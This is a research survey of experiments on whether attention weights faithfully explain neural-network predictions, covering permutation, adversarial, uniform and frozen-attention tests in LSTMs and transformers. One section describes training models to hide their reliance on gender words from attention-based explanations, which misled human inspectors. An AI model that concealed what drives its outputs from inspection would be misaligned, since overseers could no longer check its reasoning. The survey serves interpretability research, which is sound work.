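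The Qwen variants in the ablations by Xi and colleagues support the same conclusion. With noise in all heads of layers 1 to 27, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-VL still scored 79.1% on VMC-Bench, but MM-Eureka-Qwen-32B, a reasoning-oriented variant, scored 16.1%. Three smaller reasoning variants scored between 8.6% and 15.1%. The reasoning variants write out their reasoning before they answer, so errors have more room to accumulate. The evaluation also takes the answer from between special markers, so a model that lost the required format would get no credit. The plain model writes much less, so its high score shows that a model can still produce a short correct answer under the noise, but is little evidence about longer outputs.

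Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide a loss of visual evidence. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object named in a question with a different one and measured how often models still answered yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models in the noise experiment, did so in 63% of cases, and three Qwen3 models in 27% to 35%. The study also found that a model's internal support for the correct answer can weaken considerably without changing its answer. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), a training method that increased attention to image tokens left ordinary accuracy about the same, but raised accuracy from 36.8% to 42.9% when a misleading caption accompanied the image. A benchmark of ordinary questions would not have shown that improvement and could also fail to show a loss caused by noise, so the noise experiment should include questions with misleading text.

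### How much structure the average needs

Constant averages and noise keep different amounts of learned structure. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, removed parts of that structure one at a time. For every head, they measured the average attention from one vocabulary item, such as "October", to another, such as "was". The resulting table, P, holds averages between vocabulary items, whereas Hassid and colleagues averaged between positions.

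They used P to predict how the average vector of each item changes from layer to layer. Starting from the input embeddings, they computed the head's update for item s as

ẑₛ = Σₜ Pₛₜ v(cₜ)

where cₜ is the current average vector of item t and v is the learned map to values, including the output projection. They added the updates of all heads, applied the model's own feed-forward network and moved on to the next layer, without running the model on any text. The predictions covered the 1,000 most frequent items.

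The table gives the cosine similarity between predicted and true average vectors, averaged over layers. Adler and colleagues first subtracted the mean over all items, so that a component common to every item couldn't inflate the result.

| Attention used for the prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured averages P | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Each item alone, without context | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
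| Query-blind: every item uses the average row of P | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Key-blind: each item spreads its attention evenly | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled: each item uses another item's row | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |

The key-blind result for Qwen-3-14B isn't comparable with the others, because a numerical instability at the first layer produced enormous errors.

In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, the query-blind and key-blind versions did no better than treating each item as if it had no context. The reason is clearest for the query-blind version, where every item uses the same weights. A head then adds the same vector to every item, and subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining differences between items come from their own embeddings and the feed-forward networks. The advantage of the measured averages, 0.12 in GPT-2 and 0.15 in Gemma-2, comes from information about which items attend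 to which.

Shuffling the attention weights did more damage than averaging them. A shuffled row is as selective as a real one, but it supplies content that belongs to a different item. A researcher who uses only a shuffled control may therefore overestimate how much the learned pattern contributes.

The key-blind version gives a rare item the same average weight as "the", while uniform attention over the tokens of a text would give more weight to "the" because it occurs more often. The query-blind version is probably the closer analogue of a head with nearly uniform weights. These figures describe average vectors rather than performance on a task. A model could predict the next word badly even if the average vector for every word were right, because prediction depends on how each occurrence differs from the average.

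Adler and colleagues measured how replacing attention with averages affects prediction loss in Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints. They kept the tokens of each text but, for the 1,000 most frequent query items, replaced every head's output with one based on average attention and average values. For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by a few thousandths of a nat, even though training had already reduced the loss by more than three nats. At that stage, attention was still close to its random starting point, and each item received attention roughly in proportion to how often it appeared. The added loss from the replacement rose sharply from about step 128, as the heads began to respond to context.

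In trained models the cost depends strongly on the text:

| Text | Added loss in GPT-2 | Added loss in Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.82 | +2.00 |
| Ordinary text | +2.36 | +2.36 |
| Repeated sequences | +9.19 | +14.01 |
| Tasks taught by five examples | +9.90 | +18.02 |

An added loss of 2.36 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to about a tenth of its former value. Replacing the attention weights severely damages performance when the answer depends on the particular context.

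This intervention replaces the values as well as the weights, so its effect can't be attributed to the weights alone. Adler and colleagues divided the deviation of head outputs from their average into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual values. In GPT-2, unusual attention accounted for 0.18 of a total deviation of 0.29 on ordinary text, and for 0.37 of 0.46 on repeated sequences. But it also accounted for 0.22 of 0.29 on random tokens, where there was nothing to learn from the context. A large departure from average attention is therefore not in itself evidence of useful computation.

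At the end of training, the larger Pythia models had a lower ordinary loss than the smaller ones, but about the same loss after their attention weights were replaced. RoBERTa-large's advantage over RoBERTa-base similarly disappeared. Much of the advantage of larger models seems to depend on responding to the particular input, so heads that look redundant in a 7-billion-parameter model may not be redundant in a stronger one.

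## Permuted, uniform and adversarial weights in text classifiers

The best-known dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions dates from 2019, and most of its experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer, not transformers. The usual network was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, at each word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states (its values), and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. In the text classifiers, this average is the only route from the text to the prediction, so no other head can compensate when a researcher changes the weights. But each hidden state already contains information about the surrounding words, which complicates most of the results.

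### Weights compared with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

They tested whether attention weights agreed with two measures of word importance. Leave-one-out importance is how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. Gradient importance is how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

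| Texts | LSTM: weights and gradients | LSTM: weights and leave-one-out | No context: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative sentences from film reviews | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records of patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

A τ of 0.40 means the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The last column comes from a simpler network that computes each word's vector from that word alone, and its rankings agree much more closely. This suggests that mixing in context causes much of the disagreement. In an LSTM, the weight on "waste" applies to a hidden state that also describes neighbouring words, whereas deleting "waste" also changes those neighbours' hidden states.

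The choice of τ also matters, because τ counts the order of two irrelevant words as much as the order of two important ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema et al., 2020) instead used the Pearson correlation, which depends more on the large weights. In similar LSTMs, the average correlation between weights and gradients was 0.71 on SST and 0.80 on IMDB. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words add noise to τ, but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out importance still agreed with each other much better, with τ higher by more than 0.2 on average.

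### The permutation test

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights lead to different predictions. They kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times, recomputed the prediction each time and took the median change in the output. For one negative film review, which the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had most of the weight.

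A change of 0.006 matters more than it appears to, because probabilities near 0 and 1 barely respond to changes in the evidence. Moving from 0.010 to 0.016 raises the log-odds by about 0.48, enough to move a prediction from 0.50 to about 0.62. The test therefore makes confident predictions look more robust than uncertain ones.

Shuffled weights are exchangeable, so the earlier formulas for the mean and variance apply, with the hidden states as the fixed values. If the attention weights on a 179-word review have an effective number of 20 words, the output after shuffling typically differs from the plain mean of the hidden states by about 21% of their standard deviation. The permutation test is therefore close to testing uniform weights with some noise added, unless the original weights are concentrated on a few words.

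Shuffling also can't change the output much if the hidden states are nearly equal. For example, in the review "the film was dreadful", we can represent each hidden state by the log-odds it would produce on its own, because the output layer is linear up to its last step. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Weight | Weight after a swap | Similar states | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.7 | −4.0 | 0 |
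| film | 0.1 | 0.1 | −4.1 | 0 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.1 | −4.0 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0.7 | 0.1 | −4.2 | −6 |

With similar states, the swap changes the log-odds from −4.15 to −4.03 and the probability of a positive review from 0.0155 to 0.0175. With distinct states, the log-odds go from −4.2 to −0.6 and the probability from 0.015 to 0.354.

In the similar case, any weights would give log-odds between −4.2 and −4.0. The test would have the same result whether the attention layer had found the decisive word or chosen a word at random, so it is weak evidence of how well the weights were chosen. It does refute the claim that the prediction depended on the high weight on "dreadful". But the word itself may have been decisive, because the LSTM may have spread its meaning to all four hidden states. Deleting the word would then change all of them.

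Mohankumar and colleagues found evidence that this happens in real LSTMs. Conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean state, ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity, which reduced it to 0.08 on IMDB while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights changed these models' outputs significantly more than those of the ordinary LSTMs.

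Conicity is only part of the explanation, though. A cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the hidden states are far from identical, and the effect of shuffling depends on how much they differ in the direction that the output layer uses. In the diabetes task, conicity was 0.61, yet Jain and Wallace found that shuffling often caused large changes when the model had predicted diabetes. They suggest that a few words in a record, perhaps the name of the disease or of a drug, give strong evidence for the diagnosis, and the prediction drops when those words lose their attention weight.

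### Adversarial weights and two objections

Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost unchanged. In text classification, they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and ln 2, or about 0.69, for weights on entirely different words. Moving three quarters of the weight to words that had none gives a JSD of about 0.38.

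The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model still gave a probability of 0.01. The diabetes records were again an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, the search usually failed to find very different weights that preserved the prediction.

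Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to these experiments. The first is that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others, while the adversarial search picks new weights separately for every text. The search's success therefore doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights. The second is that this success is unsurprising, because a 179-word review has 179 weights to adjust and a binary classifier has only one output to preserve.

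This objection is a strong argument against treating the adversarial weights as a rival explanation, but a weaker defence of the original explanation. If someone claims that a prediction depended on the high weight on "waste", changing that weight is a reasonable test of the claim, even if the model could not have produced the new weights.

They also object that an alternative explanation does not refute the original. A review may contain both "waste" and "boring", and either could be enough for a negative prediction, so weights that highlight one of them give one of several possible explanations. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this possibility, but held that a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons. The objection also fits Jain and Wallace's example poorly, since "was" is not a second good reason to call a film bad. Its hidden state probably carries information from the rest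 of the review, so the example is better evidence that a weight on a hidden state differs from the importance of a word.

How much the dispute matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that multiple sets of weights are a problem for anyone who wants one faithful account of how a model reached its answer. They argue that the weights can still give a plausible account, and that testing plausibility requires human judges, which the earlier experiments did not include.

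### Uniform weights as a baseline

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed first checking whether a task needs attention. They trained the same LSTMs with every attention weight fixed at 1/N, where N is the number of tokens in the input. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
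|---|---|---|
| AG News, business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Anaemia, chronic or acute | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Uniform weights did about as well as learned ones on the two news datasets and SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the news datasets are poor test cases for the dispute, because there is little for the weights to explain, and they considered SST borderline. The medical records are much longer, at around 2,000 words, and the evidence may be in only a few of those words, so averaging over all of them probably dilutes it.

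However, a model trained with uniform weights can learn to do without attention, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary model ignores its learned weights. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested both models trained with uniform weights and ordinary models switched to uniform weights only after training. The changes in the table are in percentage points, except in the last row, where they are in points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality.

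| Task | Learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI, inference between two sentences | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Translation of image captions | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On IMDB and Yelp, the task hardly requires attention, but the trained model does depend on it somewhat. Uniform and shuffled weights cause similar losses, which also fits the calculation above, where shuffling amounts to uniform weights plus noise.

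Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text works only as a gate that scales the hidden states, and that the weights are more meaningful in tasks with two texts or a generated output. The size of the drop in accuracy on SNLI is weaker support for this than it seems. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their main model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects the answer only through the attention weights. Uniform weights therefore remove the second sentence's influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the level of guessing among three answers. This confirms that the weights carry essential information in this architecture, but doesn't show that the highest weights mark the words that mattered most.

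### Random seeds and frozen weights

A large Jensen-Shannon divergence between original and adversarial attention weights is notable only if it exceeds the divergence produced by retraining the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models with different random seeds and compared their attention weights with those of the original. On SST, the weights were similar across seeds. On diabetes records that the model classed as negative, retraining alone changed the weights considerably, so a large divergence between original and adversarial weights was less remarkable there.

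"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) tests whether the attention weights contain useful information outside the LSTM. It freezes the weights the LSTM computed for each text and uses them in a simpler network that processes each word without context. This network learns to classify the texts from the weighted average of its word representations.

| Weights used in the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
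|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Frozen from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Frozen from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than uniform weights on every dataset, and better than the weights the simpler network learned itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The advantage on SST is small, as expected from the uniform baseline.

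But weights that help another network don't necessarily faithfully explain the predictions of the network that produced them. The LSTM may give "waste" a high weight because the word is useful, yet make the same prediction when that weight moves elsewhere. The LSTM also computed the frozen weights from hidden states that reflect the whole text, so besides word importance, they may pass some of that context to a network that otherwise has none.

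### An adversary trained as a whole model

The last row of that table comes from an experiment designed to meet the objection that attention weights are not free-standing. Instead of choosing weights for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second LSTM to imitate the predictions of the original while producing different weights. They minimised

difference in predictions − λ · KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

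where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A larger λ rewards the model more for attending elsewhere.

For some tasks, an adversarial model can perform as well as the original with very different attention weights. On IMDB, an adversary whose weights had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original weights had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model's. On diabetes, F1 stayed at 0.775 up to a JSD of 0.409, but fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646 and to 0.645 at a JSD of 0.693, both below the 0.706 of uniform weights. Except on SST, there was also less freedom to change the weights than the search over individual texts had suggested.

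On IMDB, the LSTM adversary scored 0.905, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its score with uniform weights. The adversary presumably attends to words that carry little evidence themselves but whose hidden states contain evidence from elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from the simpler network's low score that the original weights capture something the adversarial ones lack. This is right about the words themselves, but it also means that two LSTMs can make nearly the same predictions when only one has weights that point to informative words.

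Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, repeated the adversarial training but examined hidden states instead of words. They ranked the states by attention weight and estimated the mutual information between the states at each rank and the model's output, which measures how informative the states are about the output. Higher-ranked states were usually more informative, and the rank correlation between attention weight and mutual information fell by only 0.02 to 0.09 in the adversarial models. One reason may be that a state with a high weight largely determines the output, so whichever state receives that weight is informative. The adversarial training did not produce different weights for question answering or sentence inference. The correlation was also much weaker for the scaled dot-product attention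 that transformers use, averaging 0.45, compared with 0.80 for the additive attention common in the LSTM studies.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could deliberately make attention weights misleading. They chose a set of words that a model needed for high accuracy and added a penalty to its training:

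−λ · log(1 − total weight on the chosen words)

The penalty is zero if those words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. In one task, the model distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the chosen words were those that indicated gender, such as "Ms." and "she". The researchers had adjusted the data so that gender helped predict the answer. In another task, the model judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the chosen words were the entire review.

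| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention to the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |

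Except for the LSTM on sentiment, the models kept their accuracy with almost no attention to words they still needed. The models compute these weights themselves, unlike the weights from the adversarial search, so inspecting them would mislead a regulator.

To see how models could stay accurate with tiny attention weights on gender words, Pruthi and colleagues set those weights to zero in models that identified the subject's gender. The LSTM still got over 99% right because it had already moved the information into neighbouring hidden states. A model that applied attention directly to word vectors dropped to about 50%. It had compensated for the tiny weights by making the vectors of the gender words much longer. Pruthi and colleagues did not identify a comparable mechanism for BERT, where they had blocked the exchange of information between gender words and the other words.

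The manipulated attention weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They said yes for 66% of the examples with ordinary attention weights and for none with the manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large. These experiments show that a model can use a word that has a low attention weight, but not that this kind of concealment occurs in models that weren't trained for it.

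### Tests on transformers

In early tests, shuffling attention weights did more damage in transformers than in LSTMs. Vashishth and colleagues permuted the weights in layers of BERT and of a translation transformer and saw a substantial effect, even on single-text tasks, where the LSTMs had lost little performance. A likely reason is that a transformer uses attention to build its hidden states. In the LSTM experiments, the recurrent layers had already built the hidden states before the shuffling.

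Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention, a much milder change than shuffling the weights. Prediction did not change in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, may have become slightly worse in the larger LLaMA, and showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in OPT. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions, so the tokens could matter even though extra attention to them didn't help. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while their null results are for distances of 40 to 90, and they ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds.

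Uniform weights remain a useful baseline for transformers too. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes a transformer trained on transitive inference, where the model learns that A ranks above B and B above C, then must infer that A ranks above C. Its learned attention weights were almost exactly uniform across 1,000 examples. An attention map would not single out any token, even though the model needs information from the tokens to answer.

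*Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes replacing raw attention weights in large language models with a measure that also includes the length of each value vector and its alignment with the other attended values. Attention sinks contribute very little by this measure. The measure identified critical tokens more reliably than metrics based on attention weights alone in interventions across several models and tasks.

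## Models trained with random or fixed attention

Training a model from the start with attention weights that can't be learned tests whether the task requires learned attention, whereas replacing the attention weights of a trained model tests what that model relies on. The results can differ because a model that never had learned attention may find another way to do the task, as some of the 2019 text classifiers did with uniform weights. If such a model succeeds, learned attention was not necessary, but failure could mean either that the task requires it or that the training went wrong.

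### Frozen-QK and MixiT

In *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, also circulated as *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained two restricted versions of a Llama-style transformer. Whether random attention is sufficient depends heavily on which of the two models one means.

Frozen-QK trains every parameter except W_Q and W_K, which keep their random initial values. These matrices hold only an eighth of the parameters in each layer. The heads still compute queries and keys from the tokens, so the attention weights depend on the input.

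In MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, a fixed random matrix replaces the attention weights themselves:

A = I + W − W̄

The attention matrix is I + W − W̄, where I is the identity matrix, W contains Gaussian noise with mean zero, and W̄ is the average noise in each token's weights. Each token's weight on itself is therefore about 1, and its weights on other tokens are small and random and can be negative. Each token's weights sum to one. There are no queries or keys, and the weights are the same for every text.

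| | Weights depend on the input | Weights ignore the input |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Standard transformer | Learned fixed patterns |
| Random | Frozen-QK | MixiT |

MixiT's attention is neither learned nor dependent on the input, so we can't tell from its failures alone which of these differences from a standard transformer caused them. Frozen-QK helps to separate the two.

The MixiT language models were small, with 12 layers and token vectors of length 512. A standard transformer of that shape has about 50 million parameters, excluding embeddings. For each task, Dong and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and model shapes.

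| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |

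In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value. The keys here are tokens in the list, not attention's key vectors. MixiT's 11.24% accuracy is no evidence of retrieval, because the number of pairs varies from 1 to 30 and picking a random value from the list would score about 13%.

The k-hop task chains several lookups. In the sequence "adcada", the last token is "a", and the token after its previous occurrence is "d". The token after the previous occurrence of that "d" is "c", which is the two-hop answer. The test used up to 16 hops. It had only 100 sequences, so a result of 99.99% is possible only if each sequence contributed many predictions.

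For language modelling, Dong and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better:

| Text | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web pages | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

They describe Frozen-QK as surprisingly close to the standard model. Its perplexity is about 34% higher on Wikipedia and 12% higher on the web pages, so "close" fits the second result better. They also call MixiT's perplexity close, which is hard to accept because it is 2.6 to 2.8 times the standard model's. The texts were only 256 tokens long, and longer texts would probably give the standard model more to look up.

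Even so, MixiT's loss of about 1 nat is smaller than the 2.36 nats that Adler and colleagues measured when they replaced the heads' outputs in a trained GPT-2 with averages. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but a smaller loss is expected for MixiT because its other parameters could adapt to fixed attention throughout training, while GPT-2 was not retrained after the replacement.

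### Why MixiT can add but can't look things up

The relevant digits are also always at the same positions, so a fixed mixture can work if later parts of the network can separate the values it combines. Several heads make this easier. If one head outputs 0.6x + 0.4y and another outputs 0.3x + 0.7y, the two outputs together determine x and y. The best MixiT model for addition had 64 heads per layer, and Dong and colleagues found that extra heads helped with addition and brackets but not with Yelp reviews. Sentiment depends mostly on which words occur in a review, so one mixture may be enough.

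In retrieval, the relevant position depends on the question. Take the list "A 3 B 5" followed by either "A" or "B". In MixiT's first layer, the output at the last position is

w₁v(A) + w₂v(3) + w₃v(B) + w₄v(5) + w₅v(question)

where v gives a token's value and the w's are fixed. Changing the question from "A" to "B" changes only the last term. A standard head can move its weight from the 3 to the 5, but MixiT's attention delivers the same mixture of the list whatever the question is.

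A feed-forward network could in principle recover the right number from that mixture, because it also receives the question. But it would have to decode the whole list and compare every key with the question, which quickly becomes hard as the list grows. Later attention layers can't select a position either, because their weights are also fixed.

The remaining combination in the first table, learned patterns that don't depend on the input, is less damaging than MixiT, at least when only some heads use them. One way to train such patterns, described in *Deconstructing Attention* (2025), is to compute the queries and keys from constant random vectors or from one fixed piece of text, while computing the values from the actual input. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) instead fits average patterns to selected heads during training and then freezes them. Freezing a quarter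 of the heads raised perplexity by less than 1%. At 124 million parameters, it also gave lower perplexity than removing the same heads, so the fixed mixing was useful. The other three quarters of the heads could still use input-dependent patterns, so the result doesn't extend to a model without input-dependent attention.

### How a model adapts to random projections

Frozen-QK can do retrieval because it can form induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer. If a text contains "Mary Smith", that earlier head copies the identity of "Mary" to the position of "Smith". When "Mary" appears again, the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "Smith" and copies it.

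The matching step uses W_Q and W_K, which are random in Frozen-QK. But the model can learn what they receive. Let e_a be the vector of the current token and e_b the vector of the token before some earlier position. Leaving out the division by √d, the induction head's score for that position is

score = e_aᵀ B P e_b

where B = W_QᵀW_K is random and frozen, and P is the map with which the earlier head copies a token's identity. P depends on value and output matrices, which can learn. If P is proportional to the inverse of B, the two cancel and the score is high only when the tokens match.

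As an invented example, let "Mary" be (1, 0) and "John" be (0, 1), and let B have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The current token is "Mary".

| Position follows | Score if P changes nothing | Weight | Score if P = 4B⁻¹ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.98 |
| John | 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.02 |

The random matrices at first favour the wrong position, and learning P corrects this without changing them. In a real head, B can't be fully inverted. The retrieval models had token vectors of length 1,024 and four heads, so each head could read at most 256 directions, and training had to put the relevant information there.

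The keys in a trained Frozen-QK model are therefore neither i.i.d. nor independent of the query, and the value-mean result doesn't apply to them. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) makes a similar point about a model whose pretrained attention matrices stayed fixed during further training. The model's attention maps could still change because training continued to update the token representations and the normalisation of queries and keys.

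Dong and colleagues show an attention map in which an induction head seems to be at work. Token 83 appeared in the list, followed by 256, and appeared again at the end as the question. In the first layer, the position of 256 attended to 83. In the second layer, the final 83 attended to 256, which was the correct answer. This is one example, not an ablation, but together with the 97% accuracy it makes an induction head the likely explanation.

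Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found the same kind of adaptation in a more restricted model. They trained only the embeddings and the output layer, leaving everything between them random. The model could still solve several algorithmic tasks, because training confined its computation to a small set of directions in which the random network already implemented the required function. It did worse at memorisation and language modelling.

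Adaptation has limits. In Dong and colleagues' retrieval experiments, Frozen-QK deteriorated sooner than the standard model as the number of pairs increased. They describe trainable queries and keys as necessary for the task in one caption, but this is true only of the longer lists.

They also offer a theorem that one layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous causal function (one whose output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones). The theorem allows any number of heads, so it implies little about a model with four heads. It also can't be right exactly as printed, because the formula in the proof has no positional encoding. Without one, the last token gets the same output after "A B" as after "B A", so the layer can't represent a function that depends on the order of earlier tokens.

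Memorisation depends more on the feed-forward networks than on attention. In a harder version of the task, the standard model stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter, Frozen-QK 2.25 and MixiT 2.18, while a model with frozen feed-forward networks stored 1.13. (The paper's running text swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and the frozen feed-forward networks, but its table and introduction agree on this order.) Freezing attention reduced storage per parameter by about a quarter, even though the task requires no lookup in the context.

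### A classification task where Frozen-QK fails

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, report a much worse result for frozen queries and keys. Their model received 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions and had to classify one more. The points came from two Gaussian clouds centred at k + μ and k − μ. Both k and μ changed with every set of examples, so the model had to infer them from the context.

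| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier that knows k and μ | 84.6% |
| Full transformer | 78.3% |
| Frozen queries and keys | 49.6% |

The full transformer was closer to the limit than it appears in the table. Estimating μ from 32 points gives a squared error of about 16/32 = 0.5, while μ has a squared length of 1. The estimated direction therefore has a cosine of about 0.82 with the true one, which lowers the best achievable accuracy from about 84% to about 79%.

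Uniform attention seems sufficient in principle, although Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the model must learn a similarity measure suited to the task. The first attention layer could give every token the average of all the points, which is roughly k. The feed-forward network could subtract this average and reverse the sign of points with one of the labels. The second attention layer could average the results to estimate μ, and the last feed-forward network could compare this estimate with the centred new point. None of these steps requires a head to select particular examples.

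The failure may therefore lie in the training. The frozen model also had only 49.7% accuracy on its training data, so poor generalisation does not explain its failure. A variant with fully trainable attention, which received each point and its label as separate tokens, also stayed at chance (49.4%). The ordinary model fell to 53.3% when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the examples, although the other 80% were still correct. Training this two-layer model was evidently fragile, and the experiment used only three random seeds.

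The way inputs become token vectors may also matter. In Dong and colleagues' retrieval task, every token has its own trainable vector, which the model can fit to the random matrices. Here a single linear map turns all the points into token vectors, so the model has less freedom before the first attention layer. Trying other learning rates, or training the same network with exactly uniform attention weights, would help show whether the optimisation is difficult or the task needs learned queries and keys.

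### Uniform attention in brain decoding

In *SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fixed attention weights at uniform values throughout training and testing in MAtt and GBWAtt, two models that classify recordings of electrical brain activity. They trained a separate model for each person, with ten random seeds. The models use only three or seven tokens, each of which summarises how signals vary together in one part of the recording.

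| Model and task | Learned | Uniform | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAtt, imagined movement | 74.84 | 74.83 | −0.01 (−0.21 to +0.17) |
| MAtt, response to flickering lights | 65.14 | 64.91 | −0.23 (−1.22 to +0.87) |
| MAtt, response to errors | 74.87 | 74.91 | +0.04 (−1.15 to +1.23) |
| GBWAtt, imagined movement | 75.21 | 74.93 | −0.28 (−0.99 to +0.31) |
| GBWAtt, response to flickering lights | 64.43 | 64.06 | −0.36 (−1.06 to +0.35) |
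| GBWAtt, response to errors | 80.97 | 80.90 | −0.07 (−0.42 to +0.26) |

The figures are accuracies in percent, except those for the responses to errors, which measure how well the model's scores separate the two classes. The largest change is 0.36 points, but several of the intervals include a loss of about one point.

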